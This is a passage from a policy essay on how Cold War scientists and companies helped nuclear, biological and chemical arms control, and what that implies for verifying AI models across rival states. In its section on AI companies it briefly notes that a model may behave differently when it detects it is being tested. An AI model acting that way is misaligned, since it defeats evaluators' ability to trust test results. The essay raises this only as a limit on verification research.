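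Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote in a 1972 report that Pugwash meetings brought together people who knew the problems well and could unofficially inform the responsible government bodies (quoted in Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). He also credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention. That list is poor evidence of Pugwash's influence, because he was trying to justify continued government support for his group. But he presumably chose arguments that would appeal to Soviet officials, so the report is reasonable evidence that they valued the meetings as a source of information.

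The Pugwash case helps explain why expert diplomacy worked, which is disputed. The scientists were useful because they had both some freedom to explore ideas and connections to people in power. Complete independence might have made them less effective.

### Seismic stations near the Soviet test site

In August 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. One of its main public arguments was that nobody could be sure of detecting secret underground tests.

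At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe what happened next in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. All three took part in the exchanges: Frank von Hippel as a physicist at Princeton, Roald Sagdeev as head of the Soviet space research institute, and Thomas Cochran as a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

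They did need permission. Cochran first wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev, but learned that the Soviet foreign ministry found his proposal unacceptable. A colleague suggested approaching the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead. In April 1986, von Hippel and a group of parliamentarians met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and exchanged polite statements with him. They then met Velikhov, who immediately asked whether they had any good ideas. One of the parliamentarians remarked afterwards, "You scientists can talk to each other!"

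The conversation led to a workshop in Moscow the following month. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the NRDC to place three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Soviet leadership's decision *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) is dated 9 July, the day the American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment. It instructed the Academy to form a team and the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the work.

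The NRDC raised the American share of the money, with quick support from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation. It also needed government permission to export the seismometers and to put stations on federal land in Nevada, and its chairman used connections in the Reagan administration to speed this up.

### What the instruments could show

Distant seismic stations can easily detect the shaking from a large underground explosion. A small explosion is harder to identify because it can resemble an earthquake or be masked by one.

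Von Hippel and colleagues give an example from Norway, where a group of seismic stations picked up signals from the Soviet Union in September 1979. The scientists saw only a distant earthquake in the slower vibrations, between about one and three per second, but found a sharp spike in the faster ones, between about three and five per second. The spike came from a nuclear test in Kazakhstan with a yield of half a kiloton, roughly a thirtieth that of the Hiroshima bomb.

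The joint project therefore used seismometers that could record fast vibrations. The team put the permanent ones in holes 100 metres deep to shield them from surface noise. Seismologists also needed to know how well the local rock carried vibrations, because the same explosion can produce a stronger signal through one kind of rock than another. In 1987, they set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons (only 1 and 2 per cent of a kiloton) beside the Soviet test site and recorded the results. In 1988, Soviet scientists joined a similar demonstration in Nevada.

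American opponents of a ban claimed that a country could weaken the signal from a test 300-fold by setting off the explosion in a huge, deep cavern. Von Hippel and colleagues call this an exaggeration. The stations could show that seismologists could detect small explosions, which made cheating harder, but could not guarantee that they would catch every muffled test.

The project brought quicker results in Congress than in the White House. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. In the *Christopher Paine Oral History* from Columbia University's AC4, Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure, recalls that even supporters of a ban had given it no chance. He had made the measure reciprocal to avoid accusations of unilateral disarmament, so the stations were not the only reason it passed.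 The Senate took another six years. President George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium into law in October 1992, and negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

Some of the best evidence that the project mattered comes from Ed Nawrocki, a Pentagon colonel who opposed it. He explained that officials had made verification their main public objection because it was a "showstopper", and that the NRDC was trying to undermine that argument. Nawrocki had no obvious reason to overstate the scientists' influence. Van der Vink and Paine also found that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring, though Paine was not neutral.

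The project gave Gorbachev, who already wanted a test ban, a way to show that he would accept foreign instruments on Soviet territory. Von Hippel thought this probably had more political impact than the Soviet testing moratorium.

Velikhov followed it with other visits. In 1987, he took members of Congress to a radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the American government said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors could see that it was an early-warning radar and that its design was unsuitable for directing a missile defence, which Americans had feared was its purpose. But the visit also supported the American complaint, because the treaty allowed such radars only on a country's borders and this one was inland. Two years later, Shevardnadze admitted the violation and the Soviet government began to dismantle the radar.

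### A warhead in the Black Sea

At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to experiment with ways of verifying limits on ship-launched cruise missiles. These missiles were small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. The US Navy opposed any inspection that would bring Soviet officials onto its ships or reveal which ships carried nuclear weapons. In 1989, Cochran complained that the US government had done nothing to carry out the agreement.

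Cochran and Velikhov decided to run an experiment themselves. On 5 July 1989, the Soviet Navy lent them the cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile in its launch tubes. Five American physicists and more than two dozen Soviet scientists took part. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls that the audience included the chief Soviet arms negotiator, a deputy commander of the Soviet Navy, three members of Congress and reporters from two major American newspapers. He also reports, at second hand, that Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide the warhead despite strenuous objections from the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory.

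In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990), Fetter, Cochran and colleagues thank American foundations and the Union of Concerned Scientists for their support and say that the American team took part as private citizens.

The experiment relied on the radioactive material that all nuclear warheads contain. Each radioactive substance gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a precise detector can identify it without anyone opening the missile. The Americans put their detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. A KGB officer was there to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they added "setup and calibration" periods and collected about 24 minutes of data.

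They found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. Fetter and colleagues estimated that they could have identified them from up to about four metres away. A Soviet helicopter with a different kind of detector, which measured neutrons, found the warhead from about 70 metres away. Two other Soviet experiments failed to find it. Both teams agreed that shielding or a nearby nuclear reactor could make detection very difficult.

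The helicopter also exposed a limit to what independent scientists knew. In December 1987, Gorbachev claimed that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Two months later, Soviet scientists came to a joint workshop in Florida with a paper that found no technical basis for the claim. Contradicting their leader was brave, but the helicopter suggests that Gorbachev was at least partly right. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the helicopter as part of a Soviet Navy system called Sovietnik, and Cochran later heard that the navy had used it to spy on American ships. The scientists in Florida probably did not know about it.

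Fetter and colleagues believed their measurements revealed no sensitive details, because many warhead designs would fit the data. But scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later compared the data with a library of American warhead designs and inferred the general type of the Soviet warhead. Cochran thought this did no harm to Soviet security, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed that such measurements were safe.

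It is hard to show that the experiment changed policy. Cochran told Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer, that the Soviet Union might move short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships to storage on land if the United States did the same. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because nobody had yet found an effective way to verify such a move.

In September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would remove the weapons anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later. Both sides carried out their pledges without joint verification, so they did not use what the experiment had demonstrated. The failed coup in Moscow that August better explains the timing. Cochran thinks the demonstration's political effect mattered more than its physics, and says that even a good report rarely gets policymakers' attention. That is plausible, but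 policymakers can pay attention to a demonstration without changing policy.

### Weapons laboratories and the uranium deal

From 1990 to 1993, the NRDC, the Federation of American Scientists and a Soviet foreign ministry official organised workshops that included scientists from nuclear weapons laboratories. Participants discussed what to do with the material inside surplus warheads.

At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist who had written a book about uranium markets, spoke to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested diluting the uranium from warheads and selling it as fuel for nuclear power stations. He published the proposal in the New York Times that month. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013, the resulting programme diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium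 from about 20,000 warheads. It provided about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations and earned roughly $17 billion.

This is the clearest example of an unofficial meeting leading to a policy. The proposal has a known author and date, and the official who heard it soon had the power to act on it. The Soviet Union was entering a deep economic depression, so the money must have helped a great deal. But someone still had to work out how to turn warheads into a product, and Neff's unusual expertise was useful for that.

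The American and Russian laboratories also began working together directly. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union broke up, their directors visited each other's sites. Their governments paid these scientists and decided what they could discuss. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, later edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), in which participants recall joint experiments and work to secure nuclear material. Much of that work required access to guarded sites, which an environmental group would have struggled to get. The book is valuable as testimony, but its contributors are describing their own achievements.

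The laboratories also took up the question of how to verify the destruction of warheads after outsiders had raised it. In 1988, American officials had said that verification would be too intrusive. Von Hippel and Sagdeev led a joint study group that proposed a less intrusive method in a 1990 book. Congress then ordered the Department of Energy to study the matter. In its report, the department questioned whether verification would be worthwhile but did not rebut the method. According to Cochran, the Clinton administration later concluded that verification was possible and started joint projects between the laboratories.

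Von Hippel had described this pattern in 1989, comparing independent scientists to scouts who map territory before an army of government experts moves in. Governments often avoid research on a policy they have not yet chosen, because the results might weaken objections they want to make later. Independent scientists can do the research earlier, but they usually need people inside government to put it to use.

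### Whether the policies would have come anyway

Historians have trouble measuring the influence of these exchanges because many took place in private. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the conferences' privacy among the obstacles to research on Pugwash. The interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994) record that the Soviet archives held less than Evangelista had hoped.

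Much of the evidence comes from participants, who have an interest in remembering their work as important. The best accounts also report failures. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that a group of Soviet scientists had a negligible direct effect on the American debate over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. He also thought their studies had helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a similar system. His admission about the American debate makes his claim about Gorbachev easier to believe, but it is still one participant's opinion.

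The publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges that many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and credit only the Reagan administration with ending the Cold War. In a 2023 lecture, Evangelista listed other pressures towards cooperation, including the rough balance between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and popular protest. Foreign policy could also hinder cooperation, as when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

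The objection that leaders already wanted these results is largely correct for the Soviet side. Gorbachev had stopped testing before the seismologists arrived, and Leonid Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement before he signed the ABM Treaty. But a leader who wants an agreement may still lack a practical way to reach one. Gorbachev could not answer American doubts about verification by repeating that he was sincere, and the seismic stations gave him a better way to address them.

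American and Soviet scientists were also ready early because they had begun rebuilding their contacts in the early 1980s, when relations were very poor and few people expected a reformer in Moscow. If they had waited for Gorbachev, they would have had to find partners and develop proposals after the opportunity had arrived. Unofficial exchanges seem to have helped governments use opportunities much more than they helped create them.

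These cases are also unusual successes. Rani chose Pugwash because it looked like a "big win" and might show how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a typical meeting changes anything, and an AI company should not expect similar results from sending two engineers to a conference.

### What an AI company has and lacks

Technical standing mattered in every case, and frontier AI companies clearly have it. Their engineers understand the most capable models at least as well as Neff understood uranium markets, so a foreign expert would have good reason to listen to them, if only to learn something.

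Access to leaders is more complicated because a channel needs it on both sides. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have addressed the UN Security Council and can reach American officials. But American scientists influenced the Soviet government through people such as Velikhov, to whom Gorbachev listened, rather than by meeting its leaders themselves. An American AI company would likewise need a Chinese partner who had access to the leadership in Beijing and its trust.

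It isn't clear that such a partner exists. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet scientists had. He also notes that Chinese and American people have far more contact than Soviet and American people did, so a meeting between experts is less special. Greater freedom wouldn't necessarily help either. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (2009) found that people promoting disarmament across borders became less constrained after the Soviet political system changed in 1989, but also less effective. One likely reason is that a single well-placed adviser has less influence once more people share in decisions.

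AI companies have not yet shown that they can keep an exchange going long enough. Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the ABM Treaty, and Velikhov and Cochran had already worked together for two years when they planned the Black Sea experiment. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and unofficial AI dialogues are fairly new. Staff change jobs, and a company may lose interest in an exchange that brings no revenue. A foundation could pay for regular meetings, as foundations did in the 1980s, but the company would still have to let the same people attend year after year.

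The largest gap between the nuclear and AI cases is in physical measurement. Seismometers and radiation detectors gave both sides evidence that did not depend on trusting the other side's description. Such evidence gives considerable protection against persuasive falsehoods, such as the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, which some American scientists found plausible. A company's test report has to be taken on trust unless outsiders can run their own tests. Even then, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a warhead's radiation does not change when it is measured.

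Unlike the scientists, AI companies own what needs to be measured, which is the model. Velikhov needed Gorbachev's backing to borrow a warship for one day. The head of an AI company can offer outsiders access to a model directly, unless the company's government steps in, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. The company's role would therefore be closer to that of the Soviet Navy, which supplied the ship for the Black Sea experiment, than to that of the visiting physicists, who brought their own detector. To reassure a rival, the company would need to let someone the rival trusts measure the model with their own tools.

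## What scientists and companies did for biological and chemical arms control

The American biologists who met Soviet doctors in the late 1980s had no instrument comparable to the physicists' radiation detector, and some of the best of them came to believe a false account of how dozens of people had died.

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet industrial city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease of livestock. People can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in spores, the hardy dormant form of the bacterium. The city also had a military microbiology site, Compound 19. American officials believed that spores had escaped from a weapons programme there that breached the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty in which both countries had given up germ weapons. The Soviet government said that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

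### Why the meat story was believable

In April 1988, three Soviet medical officials told more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) summarises their account. They said a plant near the city had failed to sterilise a batch of bone meal, which people fed to their animals. The animals fell ill in late March, and some owners slaughtered them and sold the meat without the legally required inspection. By the officials' count, 96 people caught anthrax, 79 in the intestinal form and 17 in the skin form, and 64 of the intestinal cases died.

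Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had wanted a meeting about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for years. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records that he renewed his request through the secretary-general of the Pugwash conferences, which led to talks in Moscow in August 1986. He had good reasons for finding the doctors' account plausible.

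Anthrax was common in the Soviet Union, which reported 2,607 outbreaks among livestock between 1971 and 1980. In 1927, an outbreak that investigators blamed on sausage killed 27 people in Yaroslavl. Doctors also struggle to tell from symptoms alone whether a patient has inhaled or swallowed anthrax, because the same toxin does the damage in both cases. The visitors showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines, and Meselson reprinted a leaflet from April 1979 that warned residents against uninspected meat. The visitors also described poor safety practices at the bone-meal plant, where nobody had checked the steriliser's pressure and workers moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows. It seemed unlikely that anyone would invent a cover story that made Soviet authorities look so careless.

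The story also explained why almost no children had fallen ill. According to the doctors, families saved scarce meat for the adults who did the heaviest work, and schools served only inspected meat.

The rival account had come from less persuasive sources. An émigré magazine had reported an explosion at the military site and roughly a thousand deaths. The US government was also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for "yellow rain" attacks in South-East Asia, and Meselson had helped to show that the supposed toxin was bee droppings. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) made both accusations on the same page. The agency was wrong about the toxins but right that the Soviet Union had an illegal weapons programme. A scientist who had just helped to disprove the toxin claim would naturally discount the claim about the weapons programme.

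Above all, the doctors seemed honest. In October 1986, the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg questioned two doctors who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk: the infectious disease specialist V. N. Nikiforov and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya. In a memo a few days later, Lederberg (1986) wrote that he had "very little doubt" that they were describing their own experience with intestinal anthrax. Yampolskaya had not known the epidemic was politically sensitive until she met Meselson that August.

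Lederberg advised the United States to stop citing the epidemic as evidence of a treaty violation. He was more careful about Compound 19, because the medical questions did not cover what the military did there. He suggested asking whether the Soviet government would accept some form of inspection. An inspection would have tested the Soviet account better than conversations with doctors could.

### What the map showed

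Meselson kept asking to visit the city. In June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union broke up, he and a team of American and Russian researchers began investigating there. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their relatives, to find out where the patients had been before they fell ill.

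Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They knew where 66 of the 77, including some survivors, lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the daytime in the week of 2 April. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant about 50 km away. Tainted meat would be unlikely to cause cases along a straight line.

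The team even worked out the day of the release, Monday 2 April. Five patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19, and the classes began on the morning of 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, according to the city airport's records, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and it seldom did so again that month.

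The head of a Russian government committee objected that a leak from Compound 19 would have made many more people ill close to the site than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how clouds of particles disperse. In the model, the dose at the centre of the cloud falls 40-fold between 300 metres and 3 km from the source. But the cloud widens and passes over more people, so the total dose across its width falls only fourfold.

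*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) describes autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, which is consistent with the map. The photographs of damaged intestines could still be genuine, because inhaled anthrax later causes bleeding in other organs.

Meselson and colleagues estimated that the leak released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. They could not say what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing or what had gone wrong. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a recent review, attributes the leak to someone removing a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replacing it. The team also could not explain why none of the patients they identified was younger than 24. The false story did explain the lack of sick children, so fitting the facts is not enough reason to trust an account.

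Yampolskaya, a doctor who had helped to convey the false story, later helped to disprove it as one of the paper's seven authors. Much of what the Soviet doctors had reported was true. Animals died of anthrax south of the city, and officials confiscated uninspected meat and put up posters about it. A doctor who saw the patients and the posters, but never a map of the cases, could sincerely believe that meat was to blame. It is harder to say what the deputy health minister, who was in overall charge, believed.

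Foreigners could not tell whether the doctors' account was true by judging their sincerity, because people who keep a secret can decide what an honest expert sees. An AI company's safety researcher could be in the same position at a security forum, describing real test results in good faith without knowing that colleagues had kept another model from the safety team.

### What the academies discussed and what they missed

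Lederberg had questioned the two doctors during the first of three meetings on biological weapons between groups from the American and Soviet academies of sciences. Both sides quickly agreed that such weapons had no rational military use for a superpower, according to a confidential summary by the National Academy of Sciences (1986). Evgeniy Sverdlov, the biochemist who chaired the Soviet group, argued that friendships between scientists would build confidence. He said that regular contact with Alexander Rich, an American biologist at the meeting, would allow him to dismiss any allegation that Rich was developing weapons.

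That may have been true of Rich, but neither man would have learned much from the friendship about laboratories he had never visited. *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts five Soviet military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants that worked on biological weapons. Some of them did so under the cover of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which hosted the Americans.

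The group met at a Moscow institute whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was away on business. ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare* describes a Wall Street Journal series claiming that the Soviet Union had set up three laboratories under his direction to study military uses of genetics. Most of the Soviet scientists who attended were prominent civilians, and several had received their first briefing on the subject for this meeting. A delegate from the defence ministry sat through the meeting without speaking.

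In May 1988, the Soviet group came to Washington and toured part of the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. Their chairman said he would try to arrange a return visit. The National Academy of Sciences (1988) report also records a Soviet diplomat's complaint that too few countries were submitting information about their laboratories. He said the Soviet submissions went beyond what the rules required.

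The third meeting, in London in April 1989, was more technical. The convention sets no limit on how much of a dangerous microbe a country may hold for peaceful purposes. According to the minutes (National Academy of Sciences, 1989), John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, wanted to fill this gap. He proposed counting stocks in infectious doses, each enough to infect half the people exposed to it. For microbes that can kill but do not spread easily from person to person, a country would have to disclose any stock above 10¹² doses and could not hold more than 10¹⁵ without an agreed exemption. A country could exceed the upper limit to make vaccines if it held ten times as much of the microbe in killed or weakened form, but it would still have to disclose the stock.

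Alexis Shelokov, another American, listed what a laboratory should provide before foreign scientists visited, such as floor plans, records of staff infections and details of large fermentation tanks. These proposals were useful whether or not the people hearing them were honest. Anyone could check Steinbruner's arithmetic, unlike a statement that the Soviet Union had no weapons programme, which nobody in the room could verify.

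Vladimir Pasechnik, not the three meetings, revealed the programme. He ran a Leningrad institute belonging to Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug enterprise at the centre of the programme, and defected to Britain six months after the London meeting. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Gorbachev, who denied everything. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, acknowledged "a lag in implementing" the convention.

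No one could fairly expect a few days of conversation to uncover a secret the Soviet state was working hard to keep. The greater danger was that the conversations would make American scientists less suspicious, and Lederberg's advice on Sverdlovsk suggests they did.

The same network of contacts that had spread the false story later helped to correct it, but only after the government responsible for the story had fallen. Alexei Yablokov, a Soviet delegate in 1988, had become an adviser to Yeltsin by 1992, and his letters of introduction helped Meselson's team in Sverdlovsk. Shelokov and Alexander Langmuir, who had both attended the Washington meeting, co-wrote the 1994 paper.

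### Declarations that few officials read

At a 1986 conference in Geneva, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to report to each other every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These declarations are the convention's only formal confidence-building measure, and it has no inspectors to check them.

In its declaration, the Soviet Union listed the military site in Sverdlovsk and said that the site studied how diseases spread but had no pathogens. Officials at the site later told the Russian press that they had been working on an anthrax vaccine in 1979. Both statements could be true, since they concern different years, but no foreign government could check.

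In 2024, 113 states filed declarations, the highest number ever. The convention has 190 members, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, so about six in ten filed that year. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of a meeting in Geneva, the head of the UN office that collects the declarations reported 102 by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. Since 2020, the number of members that had never filed one had fallen from 62 to 35.

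Most declarations are open only to other member governments, and few officials in those governments seem to read them. When the UN office surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for national officials who handle the convention, only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' declarations, and 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on 53 interviews with experts, identifies two further weaknesses, doubtful accuracy and a lack of analysis.

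The declarations resemble an AI company's system card more than a Helsinki notice, because outsiders have little to check them against. A declaration can help a reader who already has other evidence, and regular filing may make later questions easier to ask, but a government with a secret programme can fill in the forms as easily as an honest one.

### Why chemical companies wanted inspectors

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, regularly visit private factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

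Chemical manufacturers cooperated on inspections rather than fighting them. During the 1980s, their trade associations sent experts to advise the negotiators, and companies in several countries opened working plants for trial inspections. The trials showed both sides what inspectors needed to see and what companies could keep covered. Under the final rules, when a specific suspicion prompts an inspection, a company can shroud sensitive equipment and negotiate which areas the inspectors enter. The treaty also requires inspectors to protect confidential business information. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later called the American chemical industry a valuable partner in designing these procedures.

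The companies were concerned about their reputation. Western firms had sold Iraq chemicals and equipment that it used to make poison gas in the 1980s, and the 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. A clean inspection report would help a company show that its factory made only what it said it made. Manufacturers also knew that negotiators would probably impose inspections anyway, so it made sense to help write rules they could accept.

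Chemical companies also stood to lose money if their country stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales. The association had an incentive to give a high estimate, but the threat to exports was real. Conservative senators who disliked the treaty had to argue against an industry that normally agreed with them in opposing regulation. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26.

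### Russian inspectors at Pfizer

A drug company had a very different experience under the Trilateral Agreement, which the United States, Britain and Russia signed in September 1992, after Yeltsin's admission. The agreement allowed American and British experts to visit non-military biological sites in Russia, and Russian experts to visit sites in the West.

In 1994, the Russians visited plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. One was in Indiana, on land where the US Army had built a factory during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax. Pfizer took it over after the war and made antibiotics there. The Russians had some reason to be curious, since equipment for growing one microbe can often grow another.

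Pfizer had much less to gain than the chemical manufacturers. It was opening its plants to help its government gain access to Russian plants. The visitors might learn valuable details of its production methods, and at best they would confirm that it was not making weapons. If the Russians reported something suspicious, even wrongly, Pfizer would have to defend itself against a foreign government.

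The agreement had mixed results for the governments too. The encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the visits, as calling it a "significant achievement" because it provided evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the convention from 1975 to 1991. In his view it also "failed dramatically", because Russia never fully accounted for the old programme or the activities it had inherited and continued. The visits ended without reaching Russia's military laboratories. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Russian government still maintains that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them.

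### Why drug companies resisted the protocol

From 1995, negotiators in Geneva tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, like those in the chemical treaty. They drafted a protocol, or supplementary treaty, under which an international body would regularly visit declared biological sites and investigate suspicious ones. The main trade association of American drug companies opposed the regular visits and would accept investigations only for specific and serious suspicions, and only under tight limits.

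Trade secrets were a harder problem for these companies than for chemical manufacturers. A chemical company can often show an inspector its tanks and pipes without revealing how it makes a product cheaply. In biotechnology, the most valuable secret may be a living microbe that the company has spent years improving. An inspector who took a sample could leave with a working copy that a competitor could grow. When the two academies discussed protecting business secrets in London in 1989, their only suggestion was to see how the chemical weapons negotiators solved the problem. The chemical solution depended partly on testing for a short list of substances, which suited drug plants less well.

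Inspectors would also have had more trouble reaching a clear conclusion about biological weapons than about chemical ones. A militarily useful arsenal of poison gas requires tonnes of material, and inspectors can compare what goes into a factory with what comes out. But a small stock of bacteria can grow into a large one within days, in equipment that also makes vaccines. An honest drug company could therefore be inspected and still remain under suspicion.

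The drug industry's reputation gave it another reason to refuse. Drug companies were known for curing disease, so a search for germ weapons was more likely to damage their good name than to restore it. They also faced no loss of exports like the one that had helped win over the chemical manufacturers.

### Whether industry or government sank it

In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol and ended its support for the negotiations. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the draft would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. There is a good case that government policy influenced this decision more than the drug companies did.

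The chairman of the talks had already weakened the protocol to meet American demands. Many US allies considered it the best they could get and wanted no further concessions. The United States still rejected it, which suggests that it objected to the whole approach and not only to the parts that worried companies. European governments were ready to accept the protocol, even though their countries also had large drug companies with secrets to protect.

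The US government also had biological secrets. In September 2001, the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials called this work defensive. Foreign inspectors might have disagreed, and the government had reason to keep them away even if every drug company had welcomed them.

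The negotiations required consensus, so a single government's refusal could end them. CBW Events (2025), a project that reports on the treaty meetings, argues that without this rule the talks could have continued, as several delegates wanted. Other countries had also opposed stronger measures, so the American rejection was probably not the only obstacle.

The drug industry's opposition was not fixed either. CSIS later convened experts from drug and biotechnology companies, who drew up a plan for monitoring the convention at industrial sites while protecting trade secrets. These volunteers did not speak for the whole industry, but their work suggests that the technical problem may have been solvable.

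Government policy seems to explain the final rejection better than the drug companies' resistance does. That resistance probably helped to weaken the draft beforehand, and it left the protocol without a powerful supporter in Washington. In 1997, doubtful senators had heard from manufacturers who wanted the chemical treaty, but nobody with comparable influence asked the White House to save the protocol in 2001. It is impossible to know whether such a request would have worked, given how little the administration liked the draft.

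Governments are still trying to fill the gap. In December 2025, a working group that began meeting in 2023 failed to agree on measures to strengthen the convention. CBW Events (2026) lists the group's last scheduled session for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

In one respect, an AI company is more like the drug maker than the chemical manufacturer. Its most valuable secret is the model's weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the product. Companies will therefore be more willing to accept foreign testers who can query a model but not copy it. They would have a stronger reason to help design such tests if passing them opened a market or cleared the company of a damaging suspicion, as inspections did for chemical manufacturers. Without such a benefit, a company asked to admit foreign testers to build international trust would be in much the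 same position as Pfizer.

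## What AI companies have told governments, and what followed

Pfizer let foreign inspectors into its plants because its own government needed access to Russian ones. AI companies have needed less persuading to talk to foreign officials. Between July 2023 and September 2026, at least five people from four companies addressed the UN Security Council, and others met Chinese experts in private. Anyone can compare the public speeches with what governments did next, but the private meetings are much harder to judge.

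### Opposite advice from Anthropic and Meta

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, chaired by Britain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the only company speaker. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the meeting, records his warning that governments should not leave AI development to private firms. He worried about misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology might also help them build biological weapons. He also said AI systems are unpredictable, because people find uses for them that developers never anticipated. There were no agreed standards for testing for these problems. Clark argued that reliable tests would let governments hold companies to account and let companies earn the world's trust.

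Clark argued for evaluations, but the summary records no evaluation findings, although Anthropic had one to offer. A week later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee about the company's study with biosecurity experts of whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. In the study, the models could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Foreign diplomats could read that testimony, but Anthropic had presented its evidence to American legislators and given the Security Council only the general argument.

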